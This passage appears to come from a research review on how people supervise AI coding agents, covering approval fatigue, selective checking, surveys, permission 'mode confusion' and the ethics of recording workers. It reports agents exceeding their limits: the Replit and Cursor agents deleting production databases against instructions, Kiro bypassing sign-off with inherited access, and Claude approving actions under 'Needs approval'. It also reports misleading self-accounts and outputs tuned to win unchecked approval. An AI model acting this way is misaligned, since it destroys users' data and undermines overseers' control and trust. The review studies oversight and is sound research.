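The models described so far treat the person's ability as fixed. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents gradually reduces this ability. They build on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that people get less practice as a system does more, and are less prepared when it fails. An agent's user also has to get work done while guarding against the agent's mistakes, usually under pressure to finish.

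Their most distinctive claim is that the decline could feed back into the agents. Developers train models on human feedback and often judge deployed agents by whether users approve of the result. A tired supervisor approves a fluent explanation without checking it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favors confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make the next supervisor less likely to check. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever supervisors approve results they would reject after a careful check.

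Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a potential one, and their evidence concerns separate links in it. For example, they cite research finding that people prefer and trust models that agree with them, and that experienced developers treat code as correct if it passes its tests. Some of the evidence for lost skill comes from people's own accounts or from uses such as essay writing, which differs from supervising an agent. They also answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks a person to authorize actions while a plan is under way.

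Besides the rotation of supervisors mentioned earlier, they propose several kinds of remedy:

- The interface can ask people to record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or present a finished unit of work as one change instead of many small prompts.
- Organizations can plant known errors, and give a person who misses one a break or more training.
- Software can track whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same.
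- Staff can regularly do the work without AI, so that they keep the skill to judge it.
- Managers can drop output targets and avoid choosing approvers who benefit when the work goes through.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that tracking reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to score well. The remedies also differ in their effect on the queue. If writing down one's own view first adds 3 minutes to each 15-minute review, the reviewer in the earlier example gets through 3.3 pieces an hour instead of 4, and the backlog grows by 1.7 an hour instead of 1. Each review might be better, but more work would go unreviewed. Grouping related changes, or having software check what needs no judgment, could improve the reviews and shorten the queue.

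Gan and Gan (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* without assuming that anyone is tired or careless. They model an organization that uses both people and an automated checker to find errors. Human skill fades without practice, and practice costs money. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of human skill adds while the checker works, so a well-run organization pays to maintain less skill.

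In the simulation, people working with the most informative checker detect 99.3% of errors, and people working with the least informative one detect 86.8%. When the checker first fails, detection drops to 21.5% in the organization with the most informative checker and to 75.0% in the one with the least informative. Detection starts to recover at once, and after ten periods the gap has narrowed to 6 percentage points. The organization with the most informative checker does worse only when people have to work without it, and over a long history it misses fewer errors (8.8%, against 15.0% for the other). These figures come from chosen parameters and don't describe any real organization.

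Retraining after a failure does not help immediately. Suppose an organization needs a skill level of 1 at all times, loses 10% of its skill each period, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. To get through those four periods, it must start with a skill level of 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37. Gan and Gan suggest minimum amounts of unaided practice, much as US reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to keep active status. They also cite a colonoscopy study in which doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their clinics introduced AI assistance and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in patients or effort could explain part of the fall.

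Mitchell and colleagues attribute much of the damage to tedious supervision, such as approving one prompt after another, while in Gan and Gan's model people lose skill because they check too little. Fewer prompts would reduce the tedium but might worsen the loss of skill if approving prompts counts as practice. It probably isn't much practice, since people approve nearly all prompts, perhaps often without reading them. A naturalistic study could find out by testing the same people without their usual checks at the start and again after several months.

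### The case for checking selectively

Leaving much of an agent's work unchecked can be sensible. Senders and colleagues describe an observer who weighs the effort of looking against the harm of missing something, and looks only when the chance of trouble passes a threshold. Suppose a review takes 15 minutes and a missed error takes 10 hours to repair. If reviews always catch the error, a review saves time on average when the chance of an error is above 2.5% (15 ÷ 600 minutes). If reviews catch only 40% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.25%.

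Choosing which work to review also makes better use of limited time. Suppose that in every 100 pieces of work, 20 involve customer data and each have a 20% chance of a serious error, while the other 80 are routine and each have a 1% chance. The 100 pieces contain 4.8 serious errors on average. If a reviewer has time for only 20 pieces, a random selection will contain about one of these errors on average, while the 20 that involve customer data will contain four.

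Anthropic applies similar reasoning to regulation. In its February study, it argues against requiring people to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It suggests asking instead whether people are in a position to monitor the agent and step in. On its public API, Anthropic estimates that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may come more often from experienced users.

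Anthropic sells agents and benefits from less friction, but the argument doesn't depend on its word. People approved most of the dangerous commands in its planted-command test, so more prompts of the same kind would probably add little protection. The argument is stronger for software than for other work. Anthropic notes that code is easy to test and compare before release, whereas in some fields checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it. Reviews there would take longer, so people would have to leave more work unchecked.

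Mitchell and colleagues would accept much of this, since they also want to save people's attention for decisions that need it. But someone who checks selectively might not notice that the error rate had changed. The 1% error rate for routine work is an estimate from past reviews, and a software update could make it wrong. An agent might also learn which kinds of work nobody inspects, a risk that Mitchell and colleagues raise. Checking some routine pieces at random would help with both problems. If a reviewer checks 8 of 80 routine pieces each week and the error rate rises from 1% to 10%, she has a 57% chance of checking at least one piece with an error in the first week and an 81% chance over two weeks, though she would still have to recognize the error.

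## What people say about supervising agents, in surveys and interviews

Leaving work unchecked is sensible if the person has judged that the risk is low, but a log can't show whether she did. A developer who never opened a changed file may have decided that it didn't matter, run out of time or forgotten it. The quickest way to find out is to ask, and several research teams did so in 2026, interviewing one or two dozen people at a time and surveying up to 203.

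### How developers describe the work

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who used agents at least weekly for their jobs. Each interview lasted about an hour. All three authors and 12 of the developers worked at Microsoft. Developers elsewhere often hesitated to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements.

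These developers began supervising before the agent started work, by writing standing instructions and lists of forbidden actions, working out a plan with the agent, and cutting the task into small pieces. They reviewed its output when it finished but rarely watched it run, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect this is because each small piece finished quickly. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so these findings may not hold for people who now hand over much larger jobs.

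One developer also found that correcting an agent in the middle of a run didn't get it back on track, so they would stop it, rewrite the request and start again. Counting interruptions wouldn't distinguish abandoning an attempt in this way from making a quick correction.

Developers had also found ways to shorten the review. Some read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the summary of changes. They tended to trust the agent when the work was unfamiliar. One developer had shipped a feature in the programming language Go without having known the language a month earlier. This developer had reviewed every line, and the lines "looked legit". The share of lines reviewed would be 100%, even though the developer could judge only part of the code.

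How much code people read also depended on what it was for. One developer approved every line that belonged to a larger system, because colleagues would make decisions in meetings based on how well the developer understood it. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes for demonstrations. A researcher who had only the logs would mistake this for a difference in how careful the two developers were.

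Developers in the Reddit discussions that Park and colleagues analyzed also emphasized planning. Some wrote that a detailed plan let them leave agents running for days. Others passed part of the supervision to a second agent, for example by having Codex criticize Claude's plan until the two agreed.

### Reading and approving requests

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, studied how people respond when an agent asks for permission. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026, half of them working in Sweden, and then surveyed 115 people recruited through industry contacts, Reddit and other social networks. Nobody received payment. Eight of the 115 had never noticed an agent asking for permission, which left 107 for the questions about it. People could choose several answers:

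| What people say they do | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary | 69.2% |
| Check the result at the end | 52.3% |
| Set limits in advance | 50.5% |
| Let the agent run with little monitoring | 40.2% |
| Review changes step by step | 30.8% |
| Watch which files the agent reads | 26.2% |

The 69.2% is a share of people, and someone who stops an agent once a month can truthfully choose that answer. The figure can therefore be consistent with the Microsoft interviews, in which people rarely watched, and with the sessions that Baumann and colleagues analyzed, in which people interrupted 4.5% of turns.

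Reading a file leaves no trace in the finished code, so the 26.2% who watch which files the agent reads can notice something that a review at the end would miss. In the same survey, 61.7% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. Even if that group includes everyone who watches the files, 35.5% of respondents rule out this access without watching whether the agent reads sensitive files. Some of them may have blocked the files in the settings. But 98.1% were more willing to grant a request if it was read-only, and a read-only request can still expose a password.

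Interviewees also explained why they stop paying attention. One said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster. Another often approved requests without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something or to finish something". A third said that with three hours to deliver, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it. An agent's log doesn't record deadlines, so a researcher who saw only a fast approval might attribute it to fatigue or trust.

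The survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* covers 203 developers. The team recruited 124 of them through LinkedIn and referrals and 79 through the paid research platform Prolific. Respondents lived in 25 countries, though 64% were in the United States. The team discarded most of the 583 submissions it received, largely because people had finished too quickly. One discarded response contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", presumably pasted from a chatbot.

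Of the 203 respondents, 63% said they require approval or a warning before risky actions, but 64% often approve at least one of seven kinds of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully review most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approve some actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that how much of the agent's code people review is a poor guide to how closely they read permission prompts.

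Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after the team adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents. This may be because people who approve loosely see more go wrong.

Only 20% said they log or audit what agents do. But 79% used Claude Code, which saves session logs on the user's computer by default, so many of the others probably have records they never open. Researchers could collect those files for a study.

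Most respondents (83%) said agents had lightened their workload. But 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. Half of all respondents reported both, or about 60% of those who reported a lighter workload. The most demanding activities included understanding code they hadn't written and tracking changes across files, sessions or agents. Half of respondents also agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

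How much freedom developers gave their agents depended more on the developer than on the kind of work. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in their ratings, while differences between activities, such as testing and planning, accounted for 2.1%. The rest includes measurement error and individual habits that vary by activity. Researchers running a naturalistic study would therefore probably learn more by observing a hundred people for a week than ten people for ten weeks.

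### When people want the agent to ask

Few people want to approve everything an agent does. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 21 users of coding agents before building one that adjusts how often it asks for input. Twenty had at least eight years of programming experience. Eleven wanted the agent to consult them at key milestones, and two wanted to be consulted only when something risky or unexpected came up. They worried most often about subtle bugs that pass review (13 people) and losing their own understanding of the code (12). Asking for approval before each command would do little about either problem.

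In the larger survey, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted this when the instructions were ambiguous. Logs show that Claude Code users reject a large share of the plans they see and very few of the prompts, as one would expect from people who want to be consulted about direction rather than each step.

### Five strategies for supervising several agents

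Running several agents at once creates extra work. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people at Microsoft Research with extensive experience doing this, half of them PhD interns, and had them walk through a real project on screen. Eight usually ran three sessions at once. They mostly started extra sessions to fill the time spent waiting for the first, and they estimated that 45.3% of their coding involved several agents. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the agents took effort. One couldn't remember their instructions to an agent in another window.

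Long and colleagues grouped the ways people coped into five strategies. The last column of the table covers what a naturalistic study could record.

| Strategy | What developers did | What a recording could capture |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Split the goal into tasks, chose one for close attention, and wrote down constraints and success criteria | The written instructions, though little of the thinking behind them |
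| Isolating | Gave agents separate files, branches or whole projects | Which agents edited the same files |
| Logging | Kept notes on plans, attempts and decisions for each task | The notes, if they are saved with the project |
| Observing | Arranged windows so that one glance could reach every session | Window layout and gaze, but nothing in the agent's log |
| Triaging | Decided which session needed attention next | The time between an agent's question and the answer |

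Eleven of the 14 participants isolated their agents, dividing the work so that none would touch another's output. One who had let agents overlap found that reconciling their changes took longer than doing the tasks in sequence would have. One developer instead accepted the overlap and resolved the conflicts afterward.

Seven people kept notes, partly for themselves and partly for the next session. One of them caught up by reading the notes and reported not looking at code. Notes leave people with less to remember, but the agent may have written them, so reading them is a weaker check than reading the work.

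Ten of the 14 people could see every session without switching windows, and even they missed things. People usually stepped in when an agent had finished, had a question, had hit an error, or was taking unusually long. Questions and errors needed the fastest response, but people missed these most often and would come back to find a session stuck. An agent does no work while its question goes unnoticed, so a person can keep fewer agents busy than the formula based on neglect time would give.

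Long and colleagues then built a dashboard around the five strategies and tested it on 16 other people at the company, most of them fairly new to running parallel agents. Each person had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the dashboard and 20 minutes for six others without it. With the dashboard, they finished an average of 5.69 tasks instead of 4.19, and the most agents they ran at once averaged 3.25 instead of 2.31. They said tracking the agents took less effort, but they didn't feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting them. Participants didn't have to review the code, so in real work some of the time saved would probably go into reviewing the additional output.

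### Choosing not to look, and not noticing

Before the experiment with planted defects, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its output without careful checking. Some had done so on purpose. One knew it wasn't good practice and called it a discipline problem rather than an awareness problem. Others checked less when a task mattered little or the AI had done well so far. The model of selective checking assumes deliberate choices like these.

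But another interviewee said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly." Several noticed a lapse only when something went wrong, such as an AI citing an article that didn't exist. People can therefore explain deliberate neglect fairly well in interviews, but they can report unintentional neglect only if a failure has exposed it.

### Comparing accounts with recordings

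The wording of a question can affect the answers a lot. Of Salerno and colleagues' 107 respondents, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is a vaguer and more flattering statement. In the same survey, 33.6% admitted that they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate.

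The logged approval rate of about 97% is consistent with either careful or careless reading, so the planted dangerous command is a better test of the 47.7% who said they read carefully. Testers refused the command in 13.6% of cases, and that figure should have been much higher if half of them had been reading carefully. The testers were not the survey respondents, and the setting was artificial, so the comparison can't show how much any one person exaggerates, but it suggests treating the 47.7% as an upper limit.

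Comparisons within the same person are stronger evidence, and the results depend on what people rate. In the planted-defect experiment, people's confidence was nearly useless for judging whether they had missed a defect. They were usually confident in solutions whose defects they had missed, and their average confidence barely changed after they saw their first-round results (4.17 out of 5 before, 4.09 after).

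Ratings of thoroughness were more reliable, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. When people said they had checked more thoroughly than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task and run the code more often. The link was modest, with a correlation of 0.26 for time. Most of these surveys ask each person only once, so they can only compare different people's ratings, which is unreliable.

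Some participants also said they had checked more carefully in the second round. The recordings support this only in part. The share of attempts with any checking beyond the required minimum stayed at about 91%. The share in which people tested a risk related to the task's requirements rose from 50.0% to 62.9%, an increase that could be due to chance. People did get better at checking, and recognized the defect far more often (54.3% compared with 30.6%).

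People also leave out steps when they describe how they work. When developers drew diagrams of their work, Park and colleagues needed the session recordings and the developers' running commentary to fill in the missing steps. The developers had finished that work only minutes earlier, so a survey about a typical month, like the one with 203 respondents, probably misses more.

A naturalistic study could combine the two methods by asking about particular moments instead of habits. If the log shows that someone approved a command after two seconds, a researcher could replay the moment that evening and ask what the person had looked at and why. The person might say that the command was familiar, that a deadline was close or that they hadn't read it. The questions could make people more careful the next day, so the researcher should ask about only a few moments or save the questions for the last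 week of recording.

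## Knowing what an agent is currently permitted to do

A developer who approves a command after two seconds might expect the agent to ask again before it does anything serious. She could be wrong, because an agent's permissions can change during a session, between sessions or with a product update. Someone who has lost track of them may leave the agent unsupervised when it needs watching. Researchers use the term "mode confusion" for a mistaken belief about what an automated system is currently doing or allowed to do.

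### Mode confusion in aircraft and cars

The idea comes from aviation. In 1992, an Airbus A320 descending toward Strasbourg hit a mountain, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot could hold either a descent angle or a descent speed, and pilots used the same knob to set both. Entering 33 meant a descent of 3.3 degrees in one mode and 3,300 feet per minute, about four times as steep, in the other. French investigators couldn't establish exactly what the crew had done, but one of the explanations they considered most likely was that the pilots had entered an angle while the autopilot was in the speed mode.

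Automated systems can also switch modes without a command from the operator. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) connect research on such systems to failures of AI agents in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, but point out that the research dealt with trained operators and machines with fixed functions. Agents do open-ended work for people who mostly lack such training.

Drivers have to keep track of modes too. According to the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* section of Tesla's owner's manual, a gray steering wheel icon on the touchscreen means the system is available but off, and a blue one means it is controlling the car. A driver can also change the mode by accident. In the MIT recordings, small movements of the wheel were enough to end Autopilot.

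On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman inside. The driver told police the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, Stempel and Novak Jones reported for Reuters in July. He said he had changed the music and eventually "passed out".

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes, examined data from the car. According to its preliminary report, *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged self-driving but overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 miles an hour where the limit was 30. The NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

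Even with the data, "Was self-driving on?" has no simple answer. Pressing the accelerator in a Tesla overrides the speed while the system continues to steer, according to Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash*. Court records cited in Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* state that the system had signaled left and begun to turn the wheel left when the driver pressed the accelerator. The wheel then turned right, and the car headed for the house. So for some of the drive, the driver set the speed while the car steered.

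The crash doesn't show whether the driver was confused. He may have believed the car was driving itself. He may have pressed the wrong pedal, as Electrek suspects, or lost consciousness, although medical tests found no seizure, stroke or heart attack. He also had a reason to blame the car, and prosecutors have since charged him with manslaughter. His phone contained searches about self-driving being "too timid", and he pressed the accelerator several times in the same neighborhood, according to TechSpot's account of the arrest affidavit. This suggests he knew how to override the car's speed, but it doesn't show what he believed in the last few seconds.

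Only the car's log reliably showed what state the car was in, but it couldn't record what the driver believed. A study of mode confusion needs to record both, and to collect the person's belief before anything goes wrong.

### What changes an agent's permissions

Claude Code's auto mode uses an automated check. In manual approval mode, the agent asks before any action that no stored rule allows. Bypass mode has neither safeguard. Codex has comparable settings, including an automatic review and a mode called Full Access. Yan describes further layers in both products, such as stored rules and a sandbox that limits what a program can reach.

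Several things can change what Claude Code may do:

| What changes the permissions | How it happens | What the person may notice |
|---|---|---|
| A keypress | Shift+Tab on the command line, or a menu in the desktop app | The change itself, unless the keypress was an accident |
| A stored rule | The person writes one or clicks "don't ask again" | A prompt that stops appearing |
| An administrator | Central settings fix the starting mode or turn auto mode off | Whatever the employer announces |
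| A new default | Anthropic changes the mode in which new sessions start | A notice in the product |
| Repeated blocks | Manual approval returns after the automated check has blocked too many actions | Prompts that start appearing |

Claude Code's default switched to auto mode in August 2026, and on October 22 Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow a week later on individual and team plans. Enterprise plans had not yet switched. Someone who uses Claude Code on an employer's Enterprise plan during the day and a personal plan in the evening may therefore see the same command handled differently.

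The interaction between modes and stored rules is also easy to misunderstand. Auto mode sets aside any rule broad enough to let the agent run anything, such as one that allows all Python commands, because those commands would otherwise skip the automated check. The rule stays in the settings file and applies again when the person switches to another mode.

Suppose a developer stored such a rule in the spring and moved to auto mode in August. In November she has to work with customer data, so she switches to manual approval to watch the agent more closely. The agent can now run any Python script without a prompt or an automated check. Switching to the mode that sounds stricter removed the only control on those commands. The automatic fallback to manual approval could have the same effect if it also reactivates the stored rules, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether it does.

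Auto mode is also stricter than manual approval in at least one respect. Its check is designed never to approve sending code or passwords to an outside destination, even if the user asks. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

### How permissions accumulate

Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule allowing shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python. Interpreter rules are nearly as broad as allowing every command, because an agent can write any program and run it. If both figures are shares of all active users, as their sum suggests, only about 3% of the people with a rule had only narrow ones. The share with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

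Rules are only one way to loosen permissions. About 62% of users had at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. People who start every session in bypass mode may know exactly what they have allowed, but someone who clicked "don't ask again" months ago is probably more likely to be confused about it.

Wang and colleagues call the gradual spread of old permissions into new activities "overextension of delegated authority", and found it in 44 of the 695 incidents they analyzed. In one, an Amazon engineer assigned a bug to the company's coding agent Kiro in December 2025, and the agent inherited the elevated access the engineer had been given for their own job. This let the agent bypass the two-person sign-off its changes would normally have needed, and it took a cloud service in mainland China offline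 for about 13 hours.

People who write rules before an agent starts may still not know what they have permitted. In Yan's experiment with a simulated assistant, 16 of the 35 people who wrote rules chose "ask" for all four kinds of action. Five of the day's 18 actions belonged to none of the four kinds, so the assistant did them without asking, and anyone who thought it would always ask was mistaken. All five were part of the assigned work and caused no trouble.

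Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, the person approved 133 at a prompt, and only 15 ran under an "allow" rule. But that experiment was a poor test of the harm from forgotten rules, because the whole session took about 11 minutes, which left little time to forget one.

Yan also tested software that would apply such rules to real tools by having a language model sort each tool into categories. With a simulated "never" rule, the software failed to stop 14% of the tools it should have blocked. When it sorted ten deliberately difficult tools ten times each, five received different action labels across runs, so someone could remember a rule exactly and still be wrong about what it would stop.

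### Labels that mislead

Some products make it hard to know what an agent is currently permitted to do. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026 by setting permissions, assigning tasks and observing what the agents did.

- The Claude chatbot offered "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval" for each permission. Under "Needs approval", it sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft. Users could prevent this only by removing its access to the tool.
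- In Claude Cowork, an agent for desktop work, users couldn't withdraw access to a folder once they had granted it. New sessions started without the access, but reopening an old session brought it back.
- ChatGPT's chat mode asked for approval of every action that had a permission setting, and offered no way to approve in advance.
- ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no such settings. It opened Gmail freely, although the chat mode needed permission to do so.
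- Codex had a visible switch for its automatic review, off by default, but the switch covered every tool in the session at once.

A user who had selected "Needs approval" and told a researcher that Claude would always ask first would be wrong, mostly because the label is misleading. Michael and Roesner could observe the products only from outside, and the companies may have changed them since. The findings still show why a study can't treat the text of a setting as the correct answer about what an agent is permitted to do.

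Asking the agent does not solve the problem either. When Michael and Roesner asked Claude why it had created the draft without approval, it said it had inferred permission from their request. Wang and colleagues describe how Snapchat's chatbot told a user it had no access to their location and then named the nearest McDonald's.

### Mistaken users and agents that ignore their limits

An agent can surprise its user by doing something that its settings allow but the user thought they didn't, or by breaking a limit that the user understood correctly. Better displays would help with the first problem but do almost nothing for the second.

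The two recent taxonomies of agent failures don't separate users who were mistaken about an agent's permissions from agents that overstepped them. Wang and colleagues sorted incidents from two public databases into 12 types. The most common, with 261 incidents, was "boundary violation", in which the agent goes beyond what the user understood they had delegated. During the analysis, the team merged in the cases where users couldn't tell what the agent could access, so the category contains both problems.

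Mittal, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 reports of failures, which they sorted into 23 categories. Of these reports, 15.7% concerned the limits of the agent's authority, including working outside the assigned task (7.5% of all reports), taking consequential steps without asking (4.2%) and bypassing a security control (1.3%). Another 13.0% were violations of explicit instructions. The paper defines a failure by what the user expected, so an agent that took a consequential step exactly as its settings allowed could still count as failing. These counts don't estimate how common such failures are in ordinary use, because they depend on what people chose to report.

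Two database deletions had different causes. In July 2025, a company founder was using the coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software. According to accounts that Wang and colleagues collected, he had declared a freeze on code and actions and repeatedly told the agent not to change anything. The agent deleted the company's live production database, then reported that it had done so without permission during a freeze.

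The founder was right about what he had told the agent to do. But Wang and colleagues observe that he gave the limit through the same channel as his other instructions, and that an agent weighs such a limit against other requests. If he also believed that the freeze made a deletion impossible, he was mistaken. The main failure was still the agent's, because it broke an instruction that left little room for misunderstanding.

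In the other case, an agent in the code editor Cursor was doing a routine task for PocketOS in staging, a copy of a system for trying out changes. It used a Railway hosting account token, a digital key that lets software act on an account. The token had been issued for managing domain names, but it could also delete production data. The agent used it to delete the production database and all the backups stored with it, which took about nine seconds.

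Here the people were mistaken about what the token allowed, and the agent went far outside its task. Checking the permission mode in Cursor would probably not have corrected their mistake, because the token gave the agent the power to delete. Watching the agent would hardly have helped either, because the incident took only nine seconds.

Both agents afterwards admitted to breaking their rules. These statements are weak evidence of why the agents acted, since a language model can write a plausible confession whether or not it describes what happened. The log of instructions, settings and commands is a better basis for sorting such cases:

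| | What the person believed | What actually limited the agent | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | It would change nothing | An instruction, which nothing enforced | Broke the instruction |
| Cursor | The token was for domain names | Nothing that protected production data | Went beyond its task |
| The invented developer with the Python rule | It would ask before running scripts | Nothing, for Python | Stayed within its permissions |

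Only the invented developer's case is purely mode confusion. A study would overstate how much people misunderstand their settings if it attributed all three cases to user confusion, and would miss the misunderstandings if it attributed them all to agent disobedience.

Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that, among those who had experienced a given failure, changing the agent's instructions was the most common long-term remedy (36%). Users were more inclined to change permissions after failures that involved the limits of the agent's authority. Instructions are easier to write than permissions, but Replit's agent failed despite having many of them.

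### Asking people at random moments

Researchers could measure mode confusion directly by asking people at random moments what their agent is currently permitted to do, then comparing their answers with the settings. Researchers do something similar with pilots when they freeze a flight simulator, blank the displays and ask what the aircraft is doing.

The survey by Mittal and colleagues suggests that waiting for people to report problems would miss many of them. Only 36 of the 73 respondents described a specific failure of the kind the team was studying when asked to recall a time an agent had let them down, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 categories. When the same people read short scenarios, at least one person recognized each of the 23 from experience. Nobody had mentioned an excessively positive agent unprompted, yet 13 of 16 people had met one. The survey tested memory of past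 failures rather than knowledge of current settings, but people who forget a failure may well forget a rule they once set with a click.

The questions should describe a specific action, because people can know a mode's name without knowing what it does. One question might be: "If the agent tried to delete a folder outside this project now, what would happen?" The possible answers are that the agent would delete it, an automated check would decide, the agent would ask first, or something would block the deletion. A second question would be what would stop the agent if it ignored its instructions. The Replit founder could have answered the first question correctly and the second incorrectly.

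The software has to save the settings when the question is asked, since they may change a minute later. Researchers also need the effective permission, which results from combining the mode, the stored rules and the administrator's settings. The safest way to find it is to run the imagined action through the product's own permission system without carrying it out. Researchers need to list keys and tokens separately at the start of the study, because such a test would not have shown the Railway token's power to delete.

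The direction of the errors matters more than the overall score. Suppose 50 volunteers answer eight probes each, 400 in all, and for simplicity the agent either asks or goes ahead:

| | Agent would ask | Agent would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Person says "it would ask me" | 90 | 60 |
| Person says "it would go ahead" | 20 | 230 |

People are right in 320 of 400 cases (80%), but always answering "it would go ahead" would be right in 290 (72.5%), so 80% is not very impressive. When people expect the agent to ask, they are wrong in 60 of 150 cases (40%), and the agent goes ahead without asking. The 20 errors in the other direction cause only some unnecessary caution.

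The volunteers should answer first from memory and then again after looking at the screen. A driver can check the color of an icon at a glance, and people who can check an agent's permissions just as quickly don't need to remember them. If only the second answer is right, the person had forgotten, but if both are wrong, the product's labels or displays are probably misleading, as with "Needs approval".

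Like the replayed moments suggested earlier, probes may make people more careful. Researchers could measure this effect by giving half of the volunteers no probes until the final week and comparing the two groups that week. A company about to make auto mode the default for its staff could also probe them the week before, the week after and two months later, to see how long they keep believing the old permissions apply.

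A mistaken belief does the most damage when someone acts on it, so a researcher could match the volunteers' answers with the record of when they left their desks. If those who wrongly expected a prompt were more likely to walk away while the agent was running, mode confusion would help explain why some agents run unattended.

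## Consent, privacy and labor law when workers' agent sessions are recorded

To compare people's beliefs about an agent with the times they leave their desks, researchers have to record them at work, usually on a computer their employer owns. Driving researchers record people more closely, with a camera on the face and a microphone in the car, but their subjects are volunteers who can refuse at little risk. Refusing may be much riskier for an employee, and a recording of her screen also captures her colleagues' messages and her employer's confidential information.

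### How drivers agree to be filmed

Before Russell and colleagues' study began, an ethics board at Virginia Tech approved its recruitment, training, payment and data collection. The team found drivers through flyers, email lists and a database of people interested in research. A researcher met each driver at home or at work, answered questions and collected a signed consent form. Only that driver could use the car. The microphone picked up phone calls, but the team was interested in how often and how long people used their phones, not in what they said.

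A much larger study, part of the second Strategic Highway Research Program (SHRP 2), put recorders in cars that people other than the participants sometimes drove. According to an information sheet published by the National Academies, the researchers promised to delete the data of drivers who hadn't signed a consent form and to collect no identifying information on passengers. The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's *Identification of Consented Driver Trips in the SHRP 2 Naturalistic Driving Study* (2015) describes how staff went through about 5.51 million trip files to work out who had been driving. For another driving study, the institute used a camera that took permanently blurred snapshots of the car's interior, which still let researchers count passengers and roughly estimate their age, gender and seatbelt use.

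The Virginia Tech Transportation Institute's SHRP 2 driving study had a separate consent form for other people who drove a participant's car. They agreed not to drive into places that restrict cameras, including certain manufacturing plants, because the authorities might detain them or impound the car. In agent sessions, the closest equivalent to such a place is a client's confidential system, which a developer may have to open several times a day.

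After the recording ended, only selected researchers could see drivers' faces and home locations, in a secure data center. The U.S. Department of Transportation says outside researchers had to travel to a secure site to see them, and that it funded two teams to develop software that permanently obscures faces but keeps the points needed to follow expressions. The study's researchers also held a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health. According to an information sheet from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, the certificate means nobody can force them to disclose identifying information, even with a court subpoena. This protects a driver whose video might otherwise become evidence after a crash. An employee would need similar protection from her own employer, for example in a dispute over who approved a faulty change.

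### When the employer owns the computer

In April 2026, Meta told its US staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and take occasional snapshots of their screens, according to a Reuters report in BusinessWorld. The recordings were meant to train AI agents. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote that the company wanted agents to "automatically see where we felt the need to intervene". A study of overrides would collect similar data.

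Meta employees initially could not opt out. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against the program. They worried it would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared it would help build their replacements. In June, Meta let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request a permanent exclusion, though Hale (2026), in *We have heard your concerns*, thought Meta was unlikely to grant every request.

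Later that month Meta suspended the program because an engineer had discovered that people across the company could access sensitive data, including private conversations, as Stan reported in *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). Meta had promised to use the recordings only for training models and never for performance reviews, but that promise did not limit who could open the files. The company has since indicated that participation will be optional if the program returns.

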